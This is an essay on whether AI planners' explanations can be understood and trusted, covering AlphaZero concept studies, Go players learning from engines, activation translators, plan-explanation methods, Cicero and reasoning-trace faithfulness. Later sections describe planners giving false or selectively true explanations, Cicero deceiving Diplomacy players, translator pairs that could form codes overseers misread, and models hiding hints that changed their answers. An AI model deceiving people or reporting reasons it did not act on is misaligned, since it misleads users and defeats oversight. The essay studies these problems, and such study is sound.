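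*Natural Abstractions* sets out proofs of several of Wentworth's theoretical results and criticises the progress of his research programme. Language models can't easily show whether AI systems arrive at human concepts independently, because they learned from human writing and could have picked up the concepts there. A strong planner that learned without human examples is a better test.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

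AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is such a planner. It began with the rules and random parameters, and learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses these to explore lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used *linear probes* to look for human concepts in the network.

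At each layer, the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. To test for a concept, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, the researchers labelled up to 100,000 positions with the right answer. They then fitted a weighted sum of one layer's activations,

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

to match the labels as closely as possible. They adjusted only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, leaving the chess network as it was, and scored the result on positions they had held back. A good score means that the layer contains the concept in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. Since some concepts are easy to read off the board itself, the researchers also probed the raw position and an untrained network for comparison.

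"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, including parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish, a chess engine with hand-written rules, and 116 concepts programmed for the study. For many of these, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. The relative piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluations settled close to those that beginners learn. Material affected the evaluations first, and subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility came later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, described much the same order after studying games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results.

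A planner trained without human games can still share many concepts with people. But a probe can find only the concepts researchers test for, and finding a concept doesn't show that the network uses it. One Stockfish concept, the imbalance between the two sides' pieces, was readable in early layers but not at the end of the network's main body, and it had almost no weight in the evaluation. During training, Stockfish's measure of threats at first became easier to read, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. When McGrath and colleagues broke down the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

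AlphaZero didn't develop the same preferences every time it was trained. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, strong players regard two replies as about equally good. Two of four training runs produced networks that gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two produced nearly as strong a preference for the other reply. Identical rules and training methods can therefore lead to planners that make different choices, though this doesn't prove that the networks had different concepts.

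### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then to teach those concepts to people. Like McGrath and colleagues, they represented a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, with one weight for each activation. But they couldn't label positions with a concept that nobody knew, so they used AlphaZero's search instead.

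For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and weaker lines that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction *v* on which the preferred line scored at least as high as the weaker ones at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves along the preferred line and a weaker line, respectively. The method favours directions that use few of the activations. If a layer had three activations, and the two lines gave (2, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 1), a direction that used only the second would separate them. The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late by choosing positions where two versions of the program, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves as best.

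Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They compared its progress with that of a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

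The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in human games, and again from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always more accurate. That removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They next studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without being given names or descriptions of the concepts, and finally attempted new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

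| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would have lost. Chess players can follow this reasoning because each part is familiar and only the combination is surprising.

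The concept behind the puzzle is harder to state. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two positions is not immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so people may be able to learn a machine's concept well enough to use it without having a word for it. That would help them plan, but a planner couldn't yet mention the concept in an explanation.

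The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is weak. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero lines, so the players may instead have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues raise. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier than the first. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but by the usual formula those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

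*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which a person looks at new positions and predicts whether each one contains the machine's concept. A player who had only become more adventurous should do badly on this test.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) introduces BinProp, a method that searches for concepts that appear more often in winning positions than in losing ones and uses them to explain moves in ordinary language. These explanations could teach a player something true about chess even if the program that chose the move never relied on the concepts they mention.

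### Watching moves and inspecting analysis

Go provides much more data on learning, because professional players have had superhuman programs to learn from since 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other programs followed.

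Several results suggest that the players did more than memorise the machines' moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, although by then 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

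An earlier study, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the players had needed to see in order to improve. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, and players had to guess at the reasons. Leela Zero, which anyone could download from October 2017, also showed the moves it had considered, an estimated chance of winning after each, and how it expected play to continue. The researchers examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move they calculated

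gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move,

with the program estimating both chances. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's victory, but it fell clearly after Leela Zero came out.

Players doing military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players on a military base had little chance to use the new programs. Their gap stayed roughly level while the other players' gap fell. The soldiers also had less time for Go of any kind, which might explain part of the difference but wouldn't explain why the other players improved only after Leela Zero appeared.

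Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning rather than from its actions. "Reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero displays, which is a list of moves with percentages. The display is close to what Karnofsky wanted from his `report` function, since it shows the options, their scores and the likely consequences, but it contains no concepts. The professionals had to supply those. They could also ask the program about any position, including ones from their own games, so the study can't separate the value of seeing its analysis from the value of unlimited practice with it. Still, this is the best evidence that experts can learn something from a fixed display that they don't learn from a planner's choices alone.

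The improvement appeared only in each player's first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues suggest this may be because later positions are too complex and differ too much from game to game. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, likewise found the largest gains early in the game. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the gains in that study levelled off at about two percentage points within two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

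People also still play far worse than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version, a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Professionals have learned some of the programs' opening strategy, but much of the programs' remaining advantage is still out of their reach.

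### Translators for internal states

Go players could study positions and expected continuations, but a language model's activations are just numbers. Researchers have trained other language models to put them into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, that take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary-language questions about them. Their training includes questions with known answers, yes-or-no tasks, and predicting the text that came before or after the activations. A good oracle should also report information that the activations contain but the surrounding text doesn't state.

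It is difficult to tell whether an oracle has found a model's intention in its activations. Suppose a language model reads that a bridge is closed and plans a route, and an oracle reports that the model is avoiding the bridge. The oracle may have found that intention in the activations, or it may have recovered the sentence about the closure and guessed what a sensible planner would do. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Oracles can also miss concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and warns that an oracle may be unable to put a concept into words even when it is present in the activations.

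A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need questions with known answers. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation *h* in words. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction ĥ points in nearly the same direction as *h*, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. Because unrelated activations can also point in similar directions, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) rescales the result:

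score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. With a floor of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.9, the score is 0.75.

A high score shows that the description identifies the activation, but the description can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. If the verbaliser wrote "the driver dislikes tolls" whenever the planner represented a closed bridge, the reconstructor could learn this code, and the false description would score very well.

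Experiments have found a milder version of this problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that as a verbaliser is trained, its descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do, but also contain more details that nothing in the context supports. The paper proposes training the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one. In tests on three families of language models, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported detail.

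Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the translators on practical tasks, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had made something up without saying so. Performance on every task improved early in training, but long training could make performance on some tasks worse. Giving the translator activations from several layers and positions improved the results and reduced false claims. These tools can therefore give investigators useful leads, but investigators have to confirm each claim in another way before relying on it.

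Translators are also least suited to truly new concepts, which matter most in this dispute. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. A translator can only describe such a concept with the nearest familiar words, and a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

### Planning outside board games

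Chess and Go are unusually well suited to learning from a machine because the rules are exact, the program can produce any number of examples, and a player soon finds out whether a new idea works. The learners in these studies also had years of training and a rich shared vocabulary. By contrast, a planner that designs a factory or a course of treatment may produce only one plan of its kind, and people may wait years to see how it turns out.

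Protein structure is a less encouraging case. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) distinguishes between discoveries that people were unlikely to make themselves but can learn and pass on, and discoveries they can't learn. It puts AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in the second group, because its superhuman predictions have not so far given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of the protein that cures cancer. But AlphaFold was built to predict shapes, not to teach, so its record doesn't rule out extracting a learnable concept from it.

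*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that Michie called a learning program strong if it could state what it had learned in explicit symbols, and ultra-strong if it could also teach people to use what it had learned. For a scientific planner, the paper proposes testing whether scientists taught by the machine can solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. A planner that passed this test would have helped people understand concepts they could not work out on their own, as Michie had hoped.

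Even then, teaching takes time. Go professionals had months to study Leela Zero's openings, and they could use what they learned in every later game. If a planner relies on an unfamiliar concept that will come up again, such as a new principle of chemistry, it may be worth training a few specialists in it. But if each plan depends on a different unfamiliar concept, the people who approve the plans will rarely have time to learn it first.

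## Whether an explanation must be fitted to its listener

Even when a planner and its listener share every concept, the usefulness of an explanation can depend on what the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" is a full answer for one driver but useless to another who drove past the barriers this morning and already knows. Karnofsky hoped a fixed printer, one not fitted to its listener, could serve both drivers, and Yudkowsky doubted it. Researchers in automated planning have built both kinds of explainer, mostly for planners with hand-written world models.

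### Letting the listener ask

A program can let people ask questions instead of guessing what they want to know. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, which Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni had singled out in 2017 as important for planners to answer. About 90 per cent of all the questions were contrastive. Most often, in 75 questions, people asked why the plan included a particular action at all.

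Their system, like Sarwar's, plans again under a constraint taken from the question. It checks the new plan against the original world model and shows both plans side by side with the differences highlighted. In one example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets around a warehouse. A user who asks why Tom doesn't unload a certain pallet sees a plan in which Tom does, and how long that plan takes. The user can then question the new plan, adding constraints one at a time.

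Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on standard planning problems. The planner failed to answer 86 of them in the time allowed, and the typical extra wait for the others was under four seconds. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals because the constraint happened to steer the search away from a poor region. Questions can therefore reveal weaknesses in a plan as well as help explain it, although people would find such weaknesses less often if the planner were far better than they were.

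Planning again with the user's alternative sometimes produces no plan. Sarwar works with hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities such as speed. No general procedure can decide whether such a problem has a plan, so when the planner fails to find one, the alternative may be impossible or the plan may just be hard to find. Sarwar therefore used a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists.

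Krarup and colleagues also gave the warehouse program to 20 volunteers. Half saw the highlighted comparison with its costs, and half saw only the two plans. Their median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 on a five-point scale with the comparison and 3 without it. People can be satisfied with an explanation they haven't understood, so these ratings are weak evidence that the volunteers learned anything. Some wanted more than a comparison, which can show that an alternative takes longer but not why. One expected a good explanation to show the logic behind each choice.

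This method is close to Karnofsky's fixed procedure, since the program has no model of the user. The user has to know what to ask and put it in the planner's vocabulary, so a driver who has never heard of a street can't ask why the route avoids it.

### Correcting the listener's beliefs

Model reconciliation starts from what the listener has got wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, complained that earlier planners had explained themselves in a "soliloquy", using only their own world model. They considered two models, the planner's, M_P, and the listener's, M_L. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner's choice π is the cheapest in its own model, so

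C(π, M_P) = C*(M_P).

It puzzles the listener when C(π, M_L) > C*(M_L), because the listener can see something cheaper. An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which makes one item in M_L agree with M_P. If M′ is the listener's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is a minimally complete explanation.

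Suppose a driver in another town can reach the station over a bridge, by a ring road or through the old town. The old town route takes 11 minutes when it is clear. Roadworks add 4 minutes and a street market adds 5.

| Route | Planner's model | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | closed | open, 9 minutes |
| Ring road | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Old town | roadworks but no market, 15 minutes | market but no roadworks, 16 minutes |

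The planner recommends the ring road, and the driver, who expected to take 9 minutes, wants to know why. The planner's model and the driver's differ on the bridge, the roadworks and the market. Once the driver learns that the bridge is closed, the ring road takes 14 minutes in the driver's model and the alternative takes 16, so the ring road is the best route in that model too. The explanation is therefore "the bridge is closed", and it leaves out the driver's two mistakes about the old town. Schild and colleagues used a definition of the same form for traffic, but assumed that every driver expects the roads to be clear.

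A minimal explanation can fail once the listener learns more. If the driver notices that there is no market today, the old town seems to take 11 minutes and the ring road looks like a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also defined a *monotonic* explanation, which stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the listener discovers. In this example, it is "the bridge is closed and there are roadworks in the old town". With the roadworks, the old town takes 20 minutes if the market is on and 15 if it isn't, so the ring road is faster either way.

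Their program finds the smallest explanation with A*, the algorithm that found the route on the five-junction map. It starts from the listener's model and tries corrections until the plan is optimal in the corrected model. The explainer is itself a planner. Its states are sets of beliefs the listener could hold, its actions are things to say, and its goal is for the listener to find the plan optimal. Yudkowsky expected and feared this kind of search.

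The number of corrections an explanation can leave out varies a great deal. Chakraborti and colleagues made artificial listeners by deleting parts of the planner's model at random. Two or three corrections were enough in a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the models, and one or two were enough in a problem about planetary rovers. In a delivery problem with five differences, the exact method needed four or five corrections, so it could leave out at most one. The search also slowed as the number of differences grew, because the program may have to solve a new planning problem for every set of corrections it considers. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

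The method assumes that the program has a fully accurate model of the listener's beliefs, and that the listener plans as well as the program does. The second assumption is a more serious problem for superhuman planners. A chess player and Deep Blue use the same rules, so their models of the game are identical and, by the definition above, the player needs no explanation for the pawn move. Krarup and colleagues point out that questions about plans can come from limited reasoning as well as from different models. Model reconciliation deals with missing facts, but a planner better than any human would often also have to explain consequences that people couldn't work out from facts they already had.

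### Trials with people

The same group tested the idea on people in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). They used a simulated rescue in which a robot moves through a damaged building. Its commander outside has an old map that doesn't show where rubble has blocked the way or new paths have opened.

First, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve were told only to show that each route was correct and optimal, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the program's minimal ones. People can evidently explain this way, but they don't always choose to be brief. Many agreed that corrections were necessary,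 but fewer thought them sufficient, and some added comparisons with the cost of other routes.

Then 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their outdated map and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly answered correctly. The published results cover only people who had asked, so they don't show how much the explanations helped. The maps were also simple enough for a person to plan on by eye, which made the assumption about equal planning ability roughly true.

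The robot could also avoid explaining by choosing a route that already looked right on the commander's map. The averages show what this cost.

| Robot's choice | Corrections needed | Cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best route on its own map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best route on the commander's map | 0 | 16 |

A route that needed no explanation cost almost three times as much as the best one. People still asked for an explanation of it about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to people being imperfect planners.

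People do not always want the shortest explanation. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short, and that users in one experiment valued such explanations differently even though the theory treated them as equivalent. To choose among them, a program would have to know more about its users than which facts they had wrong.

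### False corrections

The planner in the station example could instead tell the driver, falsely, that an accident has added ten minutes to the bridge route. The driver would then compare 19 minutes by the bridge with 14 by the ring road and accept the recommendation. This explanation is as short as the true one and also makes the plan optimal in the driver's model. Only the rule that every correction must agree with the planner's own model excludes it.

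Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that, without the rule, the planner could deceive people with explanations that are untrue according to its own information. They mentioned white lies as a topic for research. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a later paper by Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati, reports how people judged such lies and also discusses what doctors tell their patients. A program without the rule might even lie when a true explanation is available, because a search for the smallest set of corrections would pick one invented accident over four true corrections if either would do.

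True statements can mislead as well. Suppose the old town is completely clear today and takes 11 minutes, but the city wants traffic on the ring road and has set the planner to recommend it. The planner says only that the bridge is closed. The driver, who still believes there is a market in the old town, expects that route to take 16 minutes and chooses the ring road, which takes 14. This wouldn't count as an explanation under the formal definition, which covers only plans that are optimal in the planner's own model, but the driver can't tell whether the plan meets that condition. Requiring a monotonic explanation would prevent the deception, because such an explanation must still hold after the driver learns there is no market. But to confirm that an explanation is monotonic, the driver would need to see all the other differences between the planner's model and their own.

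These examples are much milder than the one about the patient with a disease, but they have the same structure. Model reconciliation falls between the planner in that example and Karnofsky's fixed printer. It predicts whether the listener will accept the plan, but it may use only true corrections and is designed to favor fewer of them. How safe this is depends on whether the program enforces the rule about truth, as it does here, or training only encourages it.

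### Reasons taken from the solver

Another line of work tries to guarantee that an explanation is true without modelling the listener. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies this approach to satellites that photograph the Earth. Customers order images, and a program called a solver decides which satellite takes each picture and when it sends the data to the ground. An operator may ask why the schedule leaves out a particular customer's order.

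The program adds a constraint that forces the order into the schedule, then solves the problem again. If a schedule exists, the explanation lists the orders that would have to be dropped and the value that would be lost. If none exists, the program looks for a small set of constraints that can't all hold. It removes the constraints one at a time, discarding each one if the problem is still impossible without it and putting it back otherwise. For a driver who insists on the closed bridge, it would discard the roadworks elsewhere and keep "the route must use the bridge" and "the bridge is closed".

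Khan sets three standards for these certificates. *Soundness* means the constraints belong to the solver's model and cause the conflict. *Minimality* means no smaller part of the set of constraints would be enough. *Completeness* means the set contains everything needed to prove the order impossible.

The main test had ten orders, three satellites and one ground station, on Svalbard. Seven orders were impossible. Their certificates cited a total of 15 constraints, about two per order, and all 15 passed the checks. Changing the situation based on each certificate, for example by adding storage, made all seven orders possible. The solver also produced the same explanations when run with different random seeds.

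Khan compared the certificates with a program that inspects the finished schedule and reports what seems to block each order. The program gave an irrelevant reason for two of the seven orders. For another three, one kind of satellite had no contact with the ground station and the other had too little storage, but the program mentioned only the missing contact. The comparison treats the certificates as the correct answers, so they could not score worse than the program. By Khan's account, removing either obstacle would have made these three orders possible, so an operator who knew only about the missing contact could still have fixed the problem, though perhaps not in the cheapest way. Khan, who works for Serana AI, built the test case for this purpose and did not try the certificates on operators.

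Certificates like these come close to Karnofsky's fixed printer, and their truth doesn't depend on who reads them. They are harder to use when a problem contains many conflicts. In the study described next, a task with just 19 goals had 224 minimal conflicts. All of them were real, but nobody would want to read them all, so there had to be some way to choose which ones to mention.

### Language models between user and planner

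Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, used a language model to make that choice. Their task was to plan a family's afternoon in which not everything fits; for example, a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to an evening match. An ordinary planner finds the plans, and a separate program computes the conflicts and the smallest sets of goals a user could drop to resolve them. The language model only translates the user's question into a formal query and the result into a reply suited to the conversation.

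The study compared this arrangement with a fixed one. Of 131 participants, 66 talked to the language model and 65 picked questions from a menu and read answers in set templates. Each activity was worth points, and everyone had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most points.

| | Language model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
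| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores could easily have been due to chance. But the people who used the language model rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions, partly because the model could answer one question by sending several queries to the program behind it.

This is the most direct test so far of whether fitting an explanation to the listener helps, and on this task it made people happier without making their plans measurably better. The result is encouraging for fixed explainers, but the test used a single puzzle whose activities everyone already understood. Fitted language might matter more when listeners lack the concepts. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the users' questions by hand and found that the model translated 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were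 correct, so nobody knows how much of its perceived helpfulness depended on accurate answers.

Round-trip checking is one way to test whether an explanation conveys a result accurately and completely. One program turns a formal result into words, a second tries to rebuild the result from the words alone, and a third compares the rebuilt version with the original. Suppose a planner's result contains five facts: the roads A–C, C–D and D–E, the closure of the bridge, and the time of 12 minutes. If the second program recovers the three roads and the closure, all four recovered facts are correct, so soundness is 4/4. The time is missing, so completeness is 4/5.

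Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) built such a system at the bank J.P. Morgan, described in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. It explains proofs that a financial process obeys rules, such as screening a customer before a payment. Many of these proofs are sequences of steps, much like plans. They trained a small network to write the explanations and another to read them. On 420 test cases, 61.7 per cent of the explanations came back without a wrong fact. The figure rose to 90 per cent when the system could write up to 37 versions and use the check to choose among them. The best pair of general language models reached 76.1 per cent, but those models could not choose among many versions, so the comparison favours the small network.

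A writer and a reader trained together could also develop a private code that people would misread, the same risk that Šekrst and Geld raised about translators for internal states. To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues damaged the explanations before the second network read them. Shuffling the words cut the share of sound results from 61.7 per cent to 6.2, and replacing them with random words cut it to zero. They concluded that the networks had no private code. The test shows that the reader depends on the text, but shuffling the words would also destroy a code that relied on word order. Giving the explanations to people, or to a reader trained separately, would be a more convincing test. The language models generally did worse when reading another model's explanations than when reading their own, which hints that a separately trained reader might also do worse.

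### Plans that show their purpose

A planner can make its actions easier to understand instead of explaining them. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe *legible* plans, which let an observer work out the goal as early as possible. To produce one, a robot needs a model of what the observer believes about the robot.

Their observer judges each possible goal by asking how sensible the actions so far would be if that were the goal:

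R = cost of the best plan for the goal ÷ cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions.

Suppose a robot could be heading for either of two shelves, each ten steps away. After its first few steps, the shortest route that includes those steps is still ten steps for the left shelf but 15 for the right. R is therefore 10/10, or 1, for the left shelf and 10/15, or 0.67, for the right. The observer gives each goal a probability proportional to e^(R/τ), where τ sets how much inefficiency the observer will tolerate. If τ is 0.1 and the observer had no reason to favour either shelf beforehand, the observer is 97 per cent sure that the robot wants the left one. If the robot had gone straight up the middle, both R values would still be 1 and the observer could only guess.

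Turning left early may make the whole route longer, and Persiani and Hellström found that more legible plans were generally less efficient. In some of the problems they tried, plans could not be made much more legible. They also mention earlier work in which a planner could reveal its goal or hide it, depending on how the designers set up the search. As with false corrections, the model of the observer that makes a robot easier to understand could also make it better at misleading people.

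A legible plan shows people what the planner is trying to do, which is useful to someone working beside a robot. It doesn't show them whether the plan is good. A driver usually knows the planner is heading for E and wants to know why it is going through C.

### Cicero

The planners above explain a plan to someone who isn't part of it. Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy, had to talk to people whose actions its plan depended on. Seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's researchers reported in *Science* in November 2022 that over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

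Cicero combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversations so far. It chose moves for Cicero, and moves for the person Cicero was talking to that would help Cicero and that the person might agree to. The language model then wrote a message to fit both sets of moves. Before sending a message, the program estimated how it would change the other players' moves, and dropped it if it would lower Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing an attack to the player being attacked.

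The researchers wanted Cicero to be largely honest and designed its messages to match the moves it intended when it wrote them. This resembles the rule that a correction must be true. But Cicero chose what to leave out based on how it would affect the listener, and it could change its plan after making a promise. Peter Park and colleagues later collected cases that they considered deception. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterward told Germany that the attack could go ahead.

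Cicero's record shows that a rule about individual messages may not be enough when a planner gains from what its listeners do next. It doesn't show that a route planner or a medical adviser would deceive its users, because Diplomacy rewards betrayal. Cicero stored its intended moves separately from the text, so its developers could compare each message with the plan behind it, while an opponent such as England had only the message.

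## Whether the reasons given are the ones that produced the plan

Unlike Cicero, a language model that plans on its own keeps no separate record of its intended actions. There is little evidence of why it chose a plan besides its reasoning trace, and the model might have reached the plan another way and written reasons that merely fit it.

### Language models as planners

A few years ago this hardly mattered, because language models were so bad at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the best ones now match specialised planning software. They wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, pushing boxes around a grid and delivering packages. Each model had to write out a full plan without running other software, and a program checked every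 plan. They also made a second version of the problems with all the names replaced by random strings, so that a model couldn't rely on knowing what trucks and packages are.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
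| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the models' plans ran to several hundred steps. The test accepted any plan that worked, however long, and conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one and use far less computing power. A model that solves more problems than the competition's winners can evidently plan, although Fouilhé and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that language models can't reliably perform complex planning tasks on their own. They are right in the sense that nobody should use a model's plan without checking it.

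Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini often solved block-stacking problems by putting every block on the table first and then building the required stacks. That reason is short, and anyone can see from the plan that the model acted on it. Most reasons can't be seen in the plan, so researchers have to test whether they had any effect by changing the question, editing the reasoning trace or examining the network's internal computation.

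### Hints that go unmentioned

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out that the internal process of a large network may be too complicated to work out. Researchers therefore often add a consideration of their own to the request and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Suppose a driver adds "I expect it's A–B–D–E" to a request, and the planner switches to that route and explains that B is closer to E. The explanation omits the remark that changed the plan.

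Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, using multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily a complete one.

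Young then tested 12 models with downloadable parameters on 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer after a written hint. Young used another language model to classify whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
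| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9. These figures depend heavily on how the researcher poses the questions and scores the traces. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. Scoring the same traces differently raised the average to 82.6 per cent. Some answers may also have moved to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

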